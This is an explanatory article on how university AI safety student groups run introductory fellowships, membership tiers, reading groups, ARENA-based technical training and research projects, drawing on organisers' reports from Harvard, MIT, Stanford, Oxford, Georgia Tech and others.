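# Advanced programs and membership tiers in university AI safety groups

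## Why student groups began to plan for what follows the introductory course

A university AI safety group is a student organisation whose participants study the risks that advanced artificial intelligence may pose and often prepare for careers in reducing them. The groups run reading courses, invite researchers to speak, hold socials and weekend retreats, and sometimes do their own research. Many grew out of student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited time and money. These groups have since become more independent.

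The advice to plan for what follows the introductory course draws heavily on the experience of two groups in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the autumn of 2022. They are among the best documented groups, but nearly all the evidence about that semester comes from their own student organisers. Students founded the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) in 2022 and later renamed it the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, describes AISST as a community of technical, law and policy students. Its sister group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), is named after the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

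### The introductory fellowship

Most groups recruit through an introductory fellowship, a course of about six to ten weeks in which small groups of students read and discuss AI safety material with a facilitator. A "fellow" is just a participant. The format comes from effective altruism clubs. *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships*, a critique by a former fellow, describes the model that organisers there had settled on: eight weeks of small-group meetings. The early AI safety versions mostly followed AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum that the researcher Richard Ngo created in January 2021. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broadly human-level abilities.)

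The summer syllabus in MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) gives a fair idea of what the introductory course covers. Fellows first learn the basics of machine learning at their own pace, then take an eight-week course that covers roughly one topic a week. The first topic is how fast AI capabilities are growing and when they might reach AGI. The second is outer alignment, which concerns the gap between the goal developers write down and the one they mean. The third is inner alignment, which concerns systems that learn a different goal from the intended one or fake good behaviour during training. The fourth is threat models, from bioterrorism to a gradual loss of human influence. Fellows then read about monitoring and controlling a model that may be untrustworthy, about interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), and about law and policy. The last topic is research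 and careers.

According to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, each small group at Harvard meets once a week for two hours, with lunch or dinner. In a typical semester, more than a hundred people have applied and AISST has accepted about half. Fellows spend part of each meeting reading silently. HAIST and MAIA organisers explained in *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* that everyone reads one text and discusses it before going on to the next. Slower readers took about one and a half times as long as faster ones, so facilitators printed extra material for those who finished early and cut discussions short when time ran out. The organisers had tried assigning the reading as homework in spring 2022, but they thought fellows understood more and had better discussions when they had just read the text.

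Fellows rated Harvard's autumn 2022 reading groups 8.6 out of 10. Their average answer when asked how far they were considering a career in AI safety rose from 4.7 before the course to 7.4 after it. That rise is hard to interpret, because about 45 percent of fellows answered the first survey and 65 percent the last, and around 40 percent dropped out. If the least interested people left, the average would go up without anybody changing their mind, and the organisers attributed part of the rise to this.

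### The funnel

Organisers often picture a group as a funnel, a series of stages that each have fewer and more committed people than the last. The idea comes from sales, where a business attracts many people with some interest, persuades some of them to read about the product, and sells to a fraction of those. *The funnel model*, from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports effective altruism groups, applied the idea to community building. The model is mainly useful for deciding which stage to work on. A business with a good payment page but no visitors should work on attracting visitors. By the same logic, a student group with a hundred newcomers and nothing to offer them afterwards should work on the later stages.

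*A model of an EA group* applied the idea to student clubs, with four stages from a first introduction to a career. It called the loss of people along the way "leakage". Some leakage is unavoidable because organisers have limited time, and the hours spent persuading one stranger that the ideas are reasonable could instead produce a detailed career plan for a committed member. The article also described a problem that AI safety groups would later run into. Newcomers feel shut out when activities are too advanced, while engaged members get bored and leave when they are too basic. It recommended separate events for different levels, such as advanced discussion groups and career planning sessions.

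The funnel model has critics within effective altruism. Agarwalla and Khandelwal argue that it cannot account for how community building affects the community as a whole. They also cite the organiser David Nash's point that people tend to confuse being involved with having an impact. Under the funnel model, someone who takes one course and then does useful work elsewhere counts as leakage.

People in an AI safety group usually progress from mailing-list subscriber to fellow to member. A member is someone the group has admitted to its continuing community, usually after the introductory fellowship. MAIA asks applicants to have taken the course or have equivalent experience, and AISST, which has about 95 members, invites its fellows to apply. An advanced program is any activity for people who already know the introductory material, such as a reading group on current papers, technical training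 or a research project.

Students can also go on to programs outside their own university:

- ARENA is a public coding curriculum for alignment research engineering, and many groups use it for technical training.
- SPAR is a remote program that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three-month projects, at 5 to 20 hours a week according to Kairos, the nonprofit that now runs it.
- MATS is a competitive mentored research program and a common next step after student programs. Its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports.
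- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, has run courses for students entering the field.

Kairos, founded in 2024, also supports the groups themselves. It pays and advises their organisers through its Pathfinder Fellowship, work it took over from the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*.

There are many more university AI safety groups to support than there were in 2022. In the middle of that year, an organiser who tried to list every university group with significant AI safety activities knew of 16, when more than 80 universities had effective altruism groups. The estimate was about 30 by November 2022 and about 70 by late 2024. These counts are loose, since the 2022 list included effective altruism clubs that ran an AI safety course on the side. Growth has continued, and Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder went from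 15 organisers a semester to over 100. Even so, only 37 of the top 100 US universities have a group, according to *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, a 2026 appeal for new founders from AI Safety Seeding Initiative.

### HAIST and MAIA in 2022

HAIST began in spring 2022 as a weekly reading group rather than an introductory course. About 15 students met over dinner on Monday evenings to read alignment papers, and roughly half of each two-hour meeting was silent reading. To join, a student had to be considering a career in alignment, and the founders advised other groups to set a similar requirement even if it left them with five people. The group had no fixed curriculum and relied on a few members who already knew the field to choose good papers, on topics such as the inner workings of language models. Founder Xander Davies told The Harvard Crimson that the aim was to create the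 intellectual community "that I wish I'd had when I was first getting interested in it".

HAIST put depth first, but it started after a full semester of broad outreach at Harvard about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Organisers had handed out books, run reading groups and held weekly dinners. HAIST then wrote individually to people it knew to be interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. The founders credited the earlier outreach with a large part of their success. A group that copied the selective weekly meeting at a university without similar outreach might struggle to find its first 15 people.

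Columbia's effective altruism group tried something similar in the same early period. It announced a summer Advanced AI Safety Fellowship, with one three-hour meeting a week, for people who were seriously considering careers in the field and had usually taken an introductory course already.

In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT organisers prioritised breadth. Within three months, a single reading group had become two large organisations with a joint introductory fellowship. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, written in late 2022 before the course had finished, reports the results.

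| Stage | People | Share of previous stage | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | over 230 | | 100% |
| Enrolled, in 13 groups | about 130 | 57% | 57% |
| Still attending at the time of writing | about 60 | 46% | 26% |

The organisers admitted a little over half the applicants, and a little over half of those admitted later dropped out. The 130 participants started in 13 groups of about ten, while the standard course used groups of four to six. By the time of writing, the groups averaged between four and five people. A commenter from Stanford wondered whether the large groups had driven people away. Two smaller fellowships on AI governance kept 14 of their 15 participants over the same period, though the same commenter guessed that most of those people had cared about governance before they joined.

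All this took more than a dozen organisers, who each worked over ten hours a week, some of them close to full time. Nearly every facilitator had done AI safety research. The organisers also opened an office at Harvard and held two retreats, which drew 85 people in total. Few student groups could copy that, and the organisers advised smaller groups to get one or two core programs right before adding more.

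### What the organisers thought they got wrong

The organisers were pleased with much of the semester, but one of the important mistakes they listed was an "excessive focus on intro programming", which came at the expense of machine learning engineering and of advanced reading groups for experienced members.

They had planned to spend more time in the autumn on technical training and supporting research. Then more strong applicants turned up than they had expected, so they decided to run a large introductory course, a change they described as mostly intentional. An introductory course is about the easiest thing for a group to expand, since ten more students can start once there is another room, another facilitator and more printed readings. An organiser of a new group at the University of Southern California worried in the comments that this ease could distract groups from research and skill-building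 for their most engaged members.

Established members, meanwhile, had little to do. One of the Harvard organisers replied that most full members were too busy for the groups' mentored research program, which in any case started only in late October. Nor could most of them teach the introductory course, because HAIST had plenty of PhD students and professional researchers to do it. That left the weekly members' meeting and the retreats at the end of the semester. (Today AISST members with research experience do facilitate the course.)

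MIT's group, MAIA, did not run advanced meetings for its already engaged students until late in the term, and the organisers thought this had held back the kind of strong community that formed at Harvard. They wrote that they "somewhat fell into the trap" of trying to appeal to newer students while making the group less fun for experienced ones. If experienced students drift away, newcomers may also have fewer people to get to know and less reason to stay.

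That last step is plausible, but the evidence from that semester does not establish it. Attrition was much higher at MIT than at Harvard, and the organisers said they were still figuring out why, though they suggested several possible reasons. MAIA had no office, so its meetings moved between classrooms, while almost all of HAIST's took place in one comfortable building. MAIA also started later in the semester, fewer groups of friends took the course together, and MIT students may just dislike reading groups. The organisers did not include the neglect of engaged members among these reasons, but listed it as a separate mistake and blamed it for the weaker community. Since MIT differed from Harvard in all these respects at once, nobody can tell from this one semester how many fellows would have stayed if MAIA had begun its advanced meetings in September and changed nothing else.

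The course itself may have caused some of the attrition at both universities. Many fellows named recent interpretability research as their favourite part, but the syllabus did not reach it until the seventh and eighth weeks, after many people had dropped out. A group that took this as the main lesson would reorder its introductory readings and might leave its advanced programs unchanged.

The advice to favour depth was also older than HAIST. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who co-organised the two retreats, had earlier built up Stanford's effective altruism group, and recommended in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* that organisers "focus on retention and deep engagement over shallow engagement". AI safety groups had their own example in the autumn of 2022, when organisers who had meant to invest in their members spent most of their time on the introductory course.

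The organisers' plans for 2023 addressed several of the suspected causes. MAIA was to get an office in February, and the organisers began redrafting the introductory curriculum to introduce the technical material earlier. For already engaged students, they planned groups that would reimplement published papers in code, a follow-on course called Alignment 201, more research opportunities, and activities over the winter and summer breaks. A machine learning bootcamp opened first, in January 2023, run with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative for students interested in AI safety who had little machine learning experience.

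## Who becomes a member and what membership gives

A group setting up a membership has to decide who can join, what members get, what it expects of them and when they lose their place. Organisers have written a lot about entry and benefits, but much less about duties and removal.

### The Stanford plan of 2022

The most complete early design came from Stanford. In spring 2022, the organisers of its effective altruism group decided to split off a separate group, Stanford AI Alignment, and Mukobi's *The Tree of Life* (2022) set out the plans for it. The organisers did not know many of the students who came to the effective altruism group's dinners to hear an AI alignment speaker, so the usual outreach was probably missing them. The effective altruism group also had committed members who had read enough to think AI was the most pressing problem but did not feel they had the skills or opportunities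 to do anything about it.

The plan has four stages, which take their names from the parts of a tree:

- The talent pool (the soil) is every student the group can reach early in the term, through university-wide emails, other clubs and short announcements in lectures. These students come to a one-hour session with free food and books, hear an introductory talk and sign up for a reading group.
- The funnel (the roots) is the reading group itself, on technical alignment or governance. It tests whether students understand the ideas and want to work on them.
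- The pipeline (the trunk) trains the students who remain and helps them find jobs.
- The network (the branches) consists of alumni and professionals, who come back as mentors and guests.

Students entered the pipeline when they were promoted to "Core Member". They had to have finished the reading group, still be interested and seem promising to the organisers. Mukobi did not define "promising", but wanted people with "decent levels of altruism, responsibility, and safety-focus", because the training could also prepare someone to make AI more powerful.

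Some people could skip the reading group. These were mainly students who had already read a lot about alignment and planned to work on it, but still needed a community. More rarely, it might be someone who was already motivated, well suited to a non-technical role, and didn't need to study the material in depth. Promising students who arrived too late in the term would wait for the next reading group, with one-to-one meetings and invitations to some members' events in the meantime.

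After promoting people, the organisers would shift from selecting them to keeping them involved. They promised Core Members "everything we can to get you an impactful job", including regular one-to-one meetings, study groups for useful classes, and invitation-only workshops, retreats and guest events. Mukobi also thought members needed one consistent central commitment, and chose a weekly coworking session where they would share their goals. Other groups had used a paper reading group for this. Members with heavy course loads could still take part very little, and the plan had no rule for removing anyone.

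Mukobi had moderate confidence in the plan and called most of it educated guesses. According to a June 2023 note, the group's first academic year was quite successful but had "diverged significantly" from some of the plans. The note doesn't specify which ones, so the year's success can't be credited to the design as written.

### Membership at Harvard and MIT

The rules at AISST and MAIA resemble the Stanford plan, except that people become members through a formal application instead of promotion. According to AISST's undated *Membership Application*, applicants should normally have completed the technical or policy fellowship. Each track has a separate application, and fellows can apply until 27 April, near the end of the spring semester.

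MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) accepts membership applications all year. According to its *Get Involved*, as of autumn 2026, the application has technical and non-technical parts and takes about an hour, and the executive board considers each case individually. Earlier safety research can substitute for the introductory course. Applicants do not have to attend MIT but must be in the Boston area, because MAIA does not think it can properly support members who live far away.

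Both groups offer similar benefits. Members can use an office at any hour, discuss research every week and put questions to visiting researchers. Each group also holds a weekend workshop every semester. Chris Olah of Anthropic has spoken at AISST, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has spoken at MAIA. MAIA also gives members computing power for their research and hires teaching assistants for ARENA.

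Most student groups could not afford all this. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds MAIA, according to MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA*. MAIA's parent organisation, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, also supports AISST. A group without an office could still copy the weekly discussion for little more than the cost of dinner.

Both groups say little about members' duties. AISST has "a high bar for membership" and expects members to stay engaged throughout. MAIA's members help run workshops, discussions and hackathons. Neither group explains on its application page what happens to a member who stops coming.

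Other groups vary parts of this arrangement. In its *Membership Application*, CAISH at the University of Cambridge asks for good knowledge of AI safety, and the introductory fellowship is just one way to show it. Its membership benefits include priority for office space, the winter workshop and places on research programs. At the University of California, Irvine, AI Safety UCI will consider people who have read about half the syllabus on their own or taken a course from BlueDot, which teaches AI safety online. The University of Pennsylvania's group, Safe AI @ Penn, has open membership, and anyone can come to its weekly discussion of technical papers.

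### Counting members

Since entry rules differ so much, a group's size depends heavily on whom it calls a member.

| Group | Reported size | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| AISST | about 95 | members, across six Harvard schools |
| MIT AI Alignment, own website | over 300 | "active members" |
| MIT AI Alignment, MIT club directory | 127 | "members" |
| Safe AI @ Penn | 20 to 50 | members, with open membership |

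MAIA is about a third larger than AISST by the directory's count, and more than three times as large by MAIA's own count. MAIA's website also reports over 1,300 people in its Slack workspace, but that figure is a better indication of how many people have come across the group than of how many belong to it.

The directory may well be incomplete. It lists three officers, while MAIA's own page names seven people on the executive board, and members from outside MIT may not appear in a university system. But MAIA does not define "active", so the 300 could include people whom AISST would call fellows or alumni. Either number could be right for its own purpose, but an organiser could not use either to predict attendance on a given evening.

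*Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025 2026* reports that the group accepted more than 150 people into its fellowships that year and had grown to between 50 and 100 active members. Many of the fellows took part online, and some members had probably joined in earlier years, so these figures can't be used to calculate the share of fellows who became members.

Membership counts are more useful when they track one group over time, though the definition of a member can still change. A year after HAIST began with about 15 students, The Harvard Crimson counted 35, including some from MIT, with roughly 50 more people in the fellowship. The later figure of about 95 suggests that membership grew considerably even though the group kept an entry requirement.

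### What organisers agreed on in 2024

In the summer of 2024, organisers from 13 university AI safety groups pooled their opinions on how to run one, starting with an online meeting in June. The people behind the project then asked organisers at 11 universities to write about two pages each on their own groups, and seven did. They wanted separate accounts because a jointly written guide might have led organisers to repeat each other's views. In August, about 15 organisers met at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for AI safety group organisers, where they voted on 21 claims and discussed eight of them.

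Everyone who voted on membership agreed that a group should be selective, offer events and programs for members only, and "kick members out" if they had been inactive. Only one person wanted to discuss it. The vote treated these three policies as a single claim, so an organiser with doubts about the third could not support only the first two. The write-up describes no group that had removed anyone and gives no period after which a member counts as inactive.

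Groups' practices varied more than the vote suggests. Organisers mentioned reserving retreats, reading groups, research projects and some socials for members, and they considered the introductory course a good minimum requirement, though sometimes not enough. Some groups admitted practically every applicant who had finished a fellowship, while others turned some of them away. Membership mostly shows that someone completed the course and wanted to stay, but in the more selective groups it also reflects the organisers' judgement of that person.

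Campus culture explained part of the difference. To protect their reputation, organisers did not want to be much more or less selective than other clubs at their university. They warned that seeming exclusive attracts students on some campuses but does harm on others. A group at a university where most clubs are open to all has reason to be careful about copying Harvard's high bar.

Organisers disagreed more about what to select for. They voted 9 to 3 against the claim that groups should put talent above motivation when choosing people for fellowships and research projects. The claim's example was a technical fellowship turning down a highly motivated student with no computer science or machine learning experience. Everyone wanted to discuss this claim. Some groups already required applicants to be in at least their third year and to have taken a machine learning class, while others had almost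 no requirements. Organisers agreed that groups should make exceptions for particularly exciting people.

That question was about fellowships, but it also affects membership. If a group expects members to have taken its introductory course, a student who cannot get into the course will struggle to become a member later. The same organisers voted 9 to 2 for accepting fewer than half of applicants to that course, if enough good people applied. Much of the selection therefore happens before anyone applies for membership.

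That early selection is not very reliable. Georgia Tech's group accepted about 39 percent of applicants to its technical fellowship in autumn 2025 and 77 percent the next spring, when fewer people applied. Its organisers called selection "noisy" and believed they had missed several great applicants in the autumn because they ran out of places. A route like Irvine's, where students can read the material on their own, gives applicants who were turned away another way in.

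### Whether the introductory course has to come first

Most of these rules are written for students who start with a reading course. In November 2022, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that this was the wrong way to attract talented machine learning students. The author had run marketing for Columbia's effective altruism group, whose posters invited students to talk about AI. People applied, but not the strong machine learning students the author wanted. The author thought serious and ambitious students would rather build their careers than sit around having philosophical discussions.

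The post recommended that AI safety groups imitate ML @ Berkeley, a machine learning club whose roughly 50 students each put in 15 hours a week without pay. The club admits only around 7 percent of applicants. It can be that selective because it offers ambitious peers and projects that often lead to published papers. The post also suggested letting many students try research and then investing in those who did well, since it is hard to predict who will be good at it. These recommendations are hard to combine, because such a selective club has to judge most applicants before they start a project.

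There was a little evidence that technical work could attract skilled students. Organisers at the University of Southern California had begun teaching a course that combined many technical projects with material on existential risk, and 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds joined in its first semester. It was too early to know how many would go on to work on safety.

Organisers from Oxford liked the idea of projects but wanted the reading course to come first. They argued that machine learning students want research projects so badly that a group offering them straight away might fill up with people mainly interested in making AI more capable, and spend its time and money training them. They thought eight weeks of reading about AI risk would put many of those people off. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* (2022) describes how students in their group came to talks,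 then took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, then joined supervised research projects called Labs. The group later withdrew its endorsement of parts of that account.

The Stanford plan relied on a similar screen, but Mukobi was less worried about what would happen if it failed. Mukobi expected a group to do more good than harm even if it produced as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers, because so many people already work on capabilities that one more makes little difference, while safety has few researchers and plenty left to do. How much the screen matters depends partly on whether that is true, and neither Mukobi nor the Oxford organisers had figures on what their students went on to do. The course is also an imperfect test of motivation, since a student who badly wants a research project can sit through eight weeks of discussion to get one, and a student who cares about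 safety may drop out because of exams.

The post proposed a compromise in which students would complete a research training program before joining a project. The program's papers and coding assignments would have to prepare them for technical work, because the post considered it misleading to relabel the existing reading course as research training. Organisers would get to know the students during the program and could consider their concern for safety when choosing whom to admit to research. The post also suggested that the group's social life might do the most to make students care about safety, if members often talked about AI risk and invited safety researchers to dinner.

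Oxford kept roughly its original order under a later organiser, who wrote about the experience in *Mistakes I Made Running an AI Safety Student Group*. Talks and socials brought people in, and those who were interested chose whether to join reading groups and Labs. The organiser assumed that smarter people had already worked out the plan, so didn't examine it much, and later regretted this because few approaches had been tried and a completely different one might have worked better.

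At OASIS in 2024, organisers voted 5 to 2 for starting with something shorter than a full fellowship, to avoid wasting effort on people who would go no further. They also voted 7 to 2.5 against the claim that even introductory courses should include hands-on content such as coding.

Columbia's AI safety club, CAIAC, now has a technical training stage like the one in the compromise, but it comes after the reading course. CAIAC's *Advanced Technical Fellowship* (2026) is mainly for recent graduates of the introductory fellowship, who spend eight weeks building neural networks and learning research methods. The club suggests that students who already have research experience and are fluent in PyTorch, a machine learning library, look at its research groups or apply for membership instead.

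## Advanced reading groups, technical training and research projects

In late 2022, an organiser at the University of Southern California asked what a technically skilled student should do after the introductory course, and a Harvard organiser ranked research first, then more machine learning training, reading groups and outreach. Research has been hard for groups to provide because it needs mentors, while a reading group can start with little more than a room and a few people who know the field.

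### Reading groups

HAIST's members chose their readings week by week, when someone messaged the group chat about a paper they wanted to read. The paper had often come out in the past week, too recently to have a study guide, so someone in the group had to be able to explain it. In the comments on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, an organiser admitted that this wasn't an especially good system and that "we got lucky". The organiser thought most of the value came from bringing together people who already cared about alignment to read and discuss something. A group with few such people, or whose members didn't know the introductory material, would do better with a more structured reading group.

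At Durham University's group, anyone can suggest a paper, and someone gives a brief presentation before the discussion, so at least one person has prepared, according to Durham AI Safety's *Our Programs*. Three organisers at the 2024 OASIS workshop voted against letting people propose papers, though the published tally doesn't show how many voted in favour.

At MIT, Eric Michaud ran a reading group in autumn 2022 on the science of deep learning, which studies how and why neural networks learn. It did not work very well as outreach, which was MAIA's aim, but it kept about eight people active, gave them research ideas and was good for experienced members.

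The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative had similar numbers in 2025–26 with a reading group on empirical papers for graduate students. About eight people came on average, five of them regularly, and the group led to one research project. That is a modest result, but organisers at OASIS generally found it hard to attract graduate students at all.

Groups that let anyone drop in seem to have had more trouble. The University of British Columbia's group started a weekly AI policy reading group because it had nobody to lead a full course on governance. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, founders Lucy and Josh report that about five people came each week, while facilitators spent two to four hours choosing the readings and planning the session. They recommend asking for more commitment. They also tried a fortnightly discussion group on topics that participants suggested,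 which drew six to nine people. Participants' views differed so much that it was hard to maintain common ground, and the founders advise holding socials instead.

### Courses in machine learning safety

Technical training teaches students how AI systems work, usually by having them write code. In summer 2022, CAIS ran ML Safety Scholars, a ten-week online program mainly for undergraduates, with an expected workload of 30 to 40 hours a week. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, by project manager Woodside, reports that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out. Many students had assumed the advertised hours were exaggerated. Those who finished found the programming assignments hard but useful, and most said they would not have taken part without the stipend. The discussions went less well, as CAIS did not have enough teaching assistants to lead small groups, and some students found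 themselves in online breakout rooms where everyone else had their cameras off.

That autumn the Center for AI Safety offered a shorter version, Introduction to ML Safety, to students who already knew some deep learning. It took about five hours a week for eight weeks, split between recorded lectures, readings, assignments and an hour of discussion. The spring 2023 syllabus, in the Center for AI Safety's *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, starts with how engineers analyse hazards. It then covers making models behave acceptably in unusual or hostile conditions, detecting misuse and hidden functions, and measuring a model's honesty, and it ends with existential risk. Someone who helped design the course thought that it overlapped very little with AGI Safety Fundamentals, and that coding bootcamps were better for learning engineering.

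A university group could host the autumn 2022 course if it had a qualified facilitator. CAIS ran the course online by default but allowed in-person sections. It paid the facilitators, not their groups, about $30 an hour for two to four hours a week. CAIS's list of field-building projects includes the course and $2,000 scholarships for students who have found a research mentor, but no funding program for student groups.

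The University of Southern California's course drew on both ML Safety Scholars and AGI Safety Fundamentals. Its organiser had the impression that students preferred the CAIS material, especially the coding assignments, though the survey results were not in yet. The AGI Safety Fundamentals readings seemed better at making the case for existential risk. Many members remained unconvinced, so the organiser planned to add more conceptual discussion alongside the technical material. Of the 63 ML Safety Scholars graduates, 44 said the program had made them see AI safety as a more important problem, although most students had already come across the subject and the survey excluded everyone who had quit.

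### Training with ARENA

ARENA's curriculum is a set of coding notebooks that starts with the basics of neural networks. Later chapters cover transformers (the design behind current language models), interpretability, reinforcement learning, and tests of what language models can do. ARENA also teaches this material in a full-time, five-week course in London, but few students get in. The summer 2026 course had 571 applications, and 27 people started it. Of the 26 who finished, only two were full-time undergraduate or master's students.

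The notebooks are free, so a student could work through them alone. Participants in the 2026 course guessed that this would have taken them nearly ten weeks. One wrote that the main benefit of attending was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". A university group that runs its own version is mostly trying to provide that structure and motivation, and two groups took very different approaches.

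The British Columbia group accepted 15 of 26 applicants, who met on Thursdays from 5 to 9 p.m. for seven weeks, with dinner. Justice, a computer science PhD student, taught them. After warnings from other groups, the organisers had expected attendance to fall sharply, but few participants dropped out. Justice attributed this mostly to luck and thought the food was probably the most important factor. Participants could also arrive late or leave early. They worked mainly alone, pairing up only when stuck on the same problem, which may have made them more invested in the work. Justice booked a second room for anyone who wanted quiet.

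They got only halfway through the first chapter. Justice believed that other university groups got halfway through the second on average, but those groups met for eight hours a week. ARENA spends a week on the first chapter, which is about as long as the 28 hours at British Columbia, so the schedule was only part of the reason for the slow progress. ARENA's participants also have more experience and several teaching assistants. Justice thought students had arrived tired after a day of lectures, and would have preferred eight hours on a Saturday or Sunday. A couple of students kept meeting over the summer to continue the course. Justice's research background helped with answering questions, but Justice thought anyone who had finished the notebooks and knew PyTorch well should be able to teach the course.

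Georgia Tech's groups started in March 2025, partly because ARENA had so few places. Yixiong and Parv describe them in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* as accountability groups, where students worked through ARENA's material with some help. Eight people joined at first, and most planned to become full-time AI safety researchers. Online attendance was a constant problem, so the organisers intended to meet in person the next semester and provide food.

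About 40 people eventually took part in the groups, but by summer 2026 only two of them still worked with the Georgia Tech group. Mentors had helped when students asked, but the organisers decided this was not enough: "A demanding curriculum just cannot be hosted in a low contact way." They replaced the groups with two- to three-hour workshops on single topics and began helping ARENA write shorter notebooks on subjects such as attacks on language models. A two-hour workshop on AI security drew 22 fellows. The organisers think workshops take far fewer resources and help motivated students about as much, but they give no figures on what students learned from either format.

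British Columbia's program looks better in this comparison, but the two groups measured different things. Lucy and Josh reported attendance over seven weeks, while Georgia Tech counted who was still involved later. Some of the other 38 at Georgia Tech may have learned a lot and gone elsewhere. British Columbia's founders knew of a couple of students interested in applying to AI safety fellowships, but had not heard of any acceptances. Still, having a teacher in the room for four hours a week is a plausible reason students kept coming.

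Organisers at OASIS disagreed about whether to run such programs at all. They voted 5 to 3.5 against the claim that bootcamps like ARENA are too demanding for students to be worth running. They agreed more on the schedule, voting 6 to 2 for a few long, intense sessions over shorter weekly ones. Several also warned that a group should only run such a program if it has an organiser who can help people debug their code.

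The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) teaches part of ARENA in a full-time, two-week bootcamp called ARBOx instead of in weekly sessions. The first was in January 2025, just before the Oxford term. *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) describes lectures in the morning and pair programming in the afternoon, with teaching assistants to help. Participants build a small language model from scratch and replicate one or two papers. Of 19 people who answered a survey after the second bootcamp, 14 were happy with the length and the other five wanted more time. OAISI provides lunch for everyone and accommodation for people from outside Oxford. Most student groups could not afford this, but they could run similar intensive training during a vacation or over a few weekends.

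AI coding agents have made some people in the field doubt that students should spend so much time on exercises. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former teaching assistant at both ARENA and ARBOx, points out that the exercises have right answers and ready-made tests, while researchers have to decide what to try and now do much of their coding with language models. The proposal would make knowledge of the notebooks an entry requirement and spend the course on four week-long research projects. A former ARENA participant commented that coding agents can now handle many of the details in the notebooks.

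An ARBOx organiser replied that such projects would be a good next step but a poor substitute. The organiser thought much of ARBOx's value came from the confidence, motivation and sense of direction participants gained, which would be hard to get from studying the notebooks alone. The proposal's author and an ARENA organiser agreed that it was hard to measure which format would help people more. Participants in ARENA's 2026 course often asked for lessons on working with coding agents, which a group could add while keeping the exercises.

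### Research projects

The Research Fellows program at Harvard and MIT paired 20 students with mentors in AI safety and governance in autumn 2022. The program started late, so most students did little research. One organiser guessed that there were six to ten projects, with one to three students on each, and that almost none of the students had done research before. The organiser saw the program mainly as training and warned students that some projects probably would not be useful for alignment. The exceptions were a few projects in which a mentor already working full time on the problem in effect took on a research assistant. Many students were excited about AI but did not care much about safety, as the Oxford organisers had feared.

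The University of Southern California's group wanted to start a research program too, but had nobody with comparable experience. The Harvard organiser recommended machine learning training instead, which seemed almost as valuable and much easier to do well. The organiser thought students would probably get little out of projects they had devised without a mentor's help, and that a frustrating project might put them off AI safety altogether. An hour a week with each team would be plenty for a mentor, though, in the organiser's view.

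Georgia Tech's group had the same shortage. For a long time only its most involved members, mostly organisers, did any research, because no professors were actively interested in AI safety. In April 2025 the group tried using faculty from other fields as mentors, with experienced organisers managing the projects. More than 30 students responded to the call, and six projects were under way that summer. The next year, organisers met about eight more professors one to one, and several new projects followed, including a collaboration with the interpretability company Goodfire.

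Projects for graduates of the introductory course went less well. Georgia Tech's organisers gave the students project ideas, sorted them into teams and mentored them. The organisers expected only two of six projects to lead to something publishable, and both took much longer than planned. Both students and organisers said they lacked time. The organisers also thought they had made it too easy to sign up, since students could agree to take part and then do little work.

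Georgia Tech's organisers then tried to get students to start their own projects. Fellows looked through the projects listed by SPAR, picked a few mentors and proposed ideas related to their work, then spent a week or two on a research sprint. The organisers offered to help them contact outside mentors afterwards, but no fellow pursued a project. The organisers are unsure whether they should solve this problem, because people who want to contribute to AI safety will have to show initiative at some point.

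British Columbia had even less success with two sprints for its introductory students. The first was an optional project over the February reading break. A few people were interested, but nobody did one. The second was a small hackathon with no mentors in the week before final exams, and two people came. The founders blamed the timing and thought they should have made a project compulsory and told applicants so from the start. That might produce more projects, but some students who only want to read and talk would presumably not apply.

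Projects with an outside deadline have got people working. *AI Safety University Groups* describes a research retreat in February 2022 where 11 members of one group worked on entries for a contest about getting AI systems to reveal what they know. At Georgia Tech, about 12 members spent three weeks on responses to US government requests for advice on AI strategy. The work brought in public policy students and faculty for the first time, and grew into a governance working group. In both cases students did not have to find their own question, because the contest or the government had set it. Neither account reports whether the judges or officials found the submissions useful.

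### Sending members to outside programs

OASIS organisers voted 7 to 5 that research projects were generally a good activity after the introductory course. Groups that had tried running their own reported mixed success at best. Some organisers argued that student groups were not especially good at teaching basic research skills unless they had highly skilled graduate students, and that undergraduates could often find a better first project elsewhere in their university. The consensus was to generally refer members to programs such as SPAR and MATS, which would give organisers more time for activities that only a local group can run.

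Many members referred to outside programs will not get in. MATS selects about 4 to 7 percent of applicants. SPAR is easier to enter and does not require research experience, but its *Advice for applying* reports that only 13 percent of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 33 percent of those who applied to between six and ten. Some of that difference may come from differences between the applicants themselves, but a group can still pass on the advice to apply widely. Competition also varied between projects, with 249 applicants for one and five for another.

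An organiser at the University of Chicago cited this competition as a reason to keep research in student groups. An impressive first-year student with no research experience has a fairly low chance of getting into SPAR, so a group can help by providing a first project. The organiser thought this could qualify a student for an AI safety job about a year sooner. Chicago's group managed with few mentors by having experienced organisers run the projects. It usually still needed outside researchers, but only for a little of their time.

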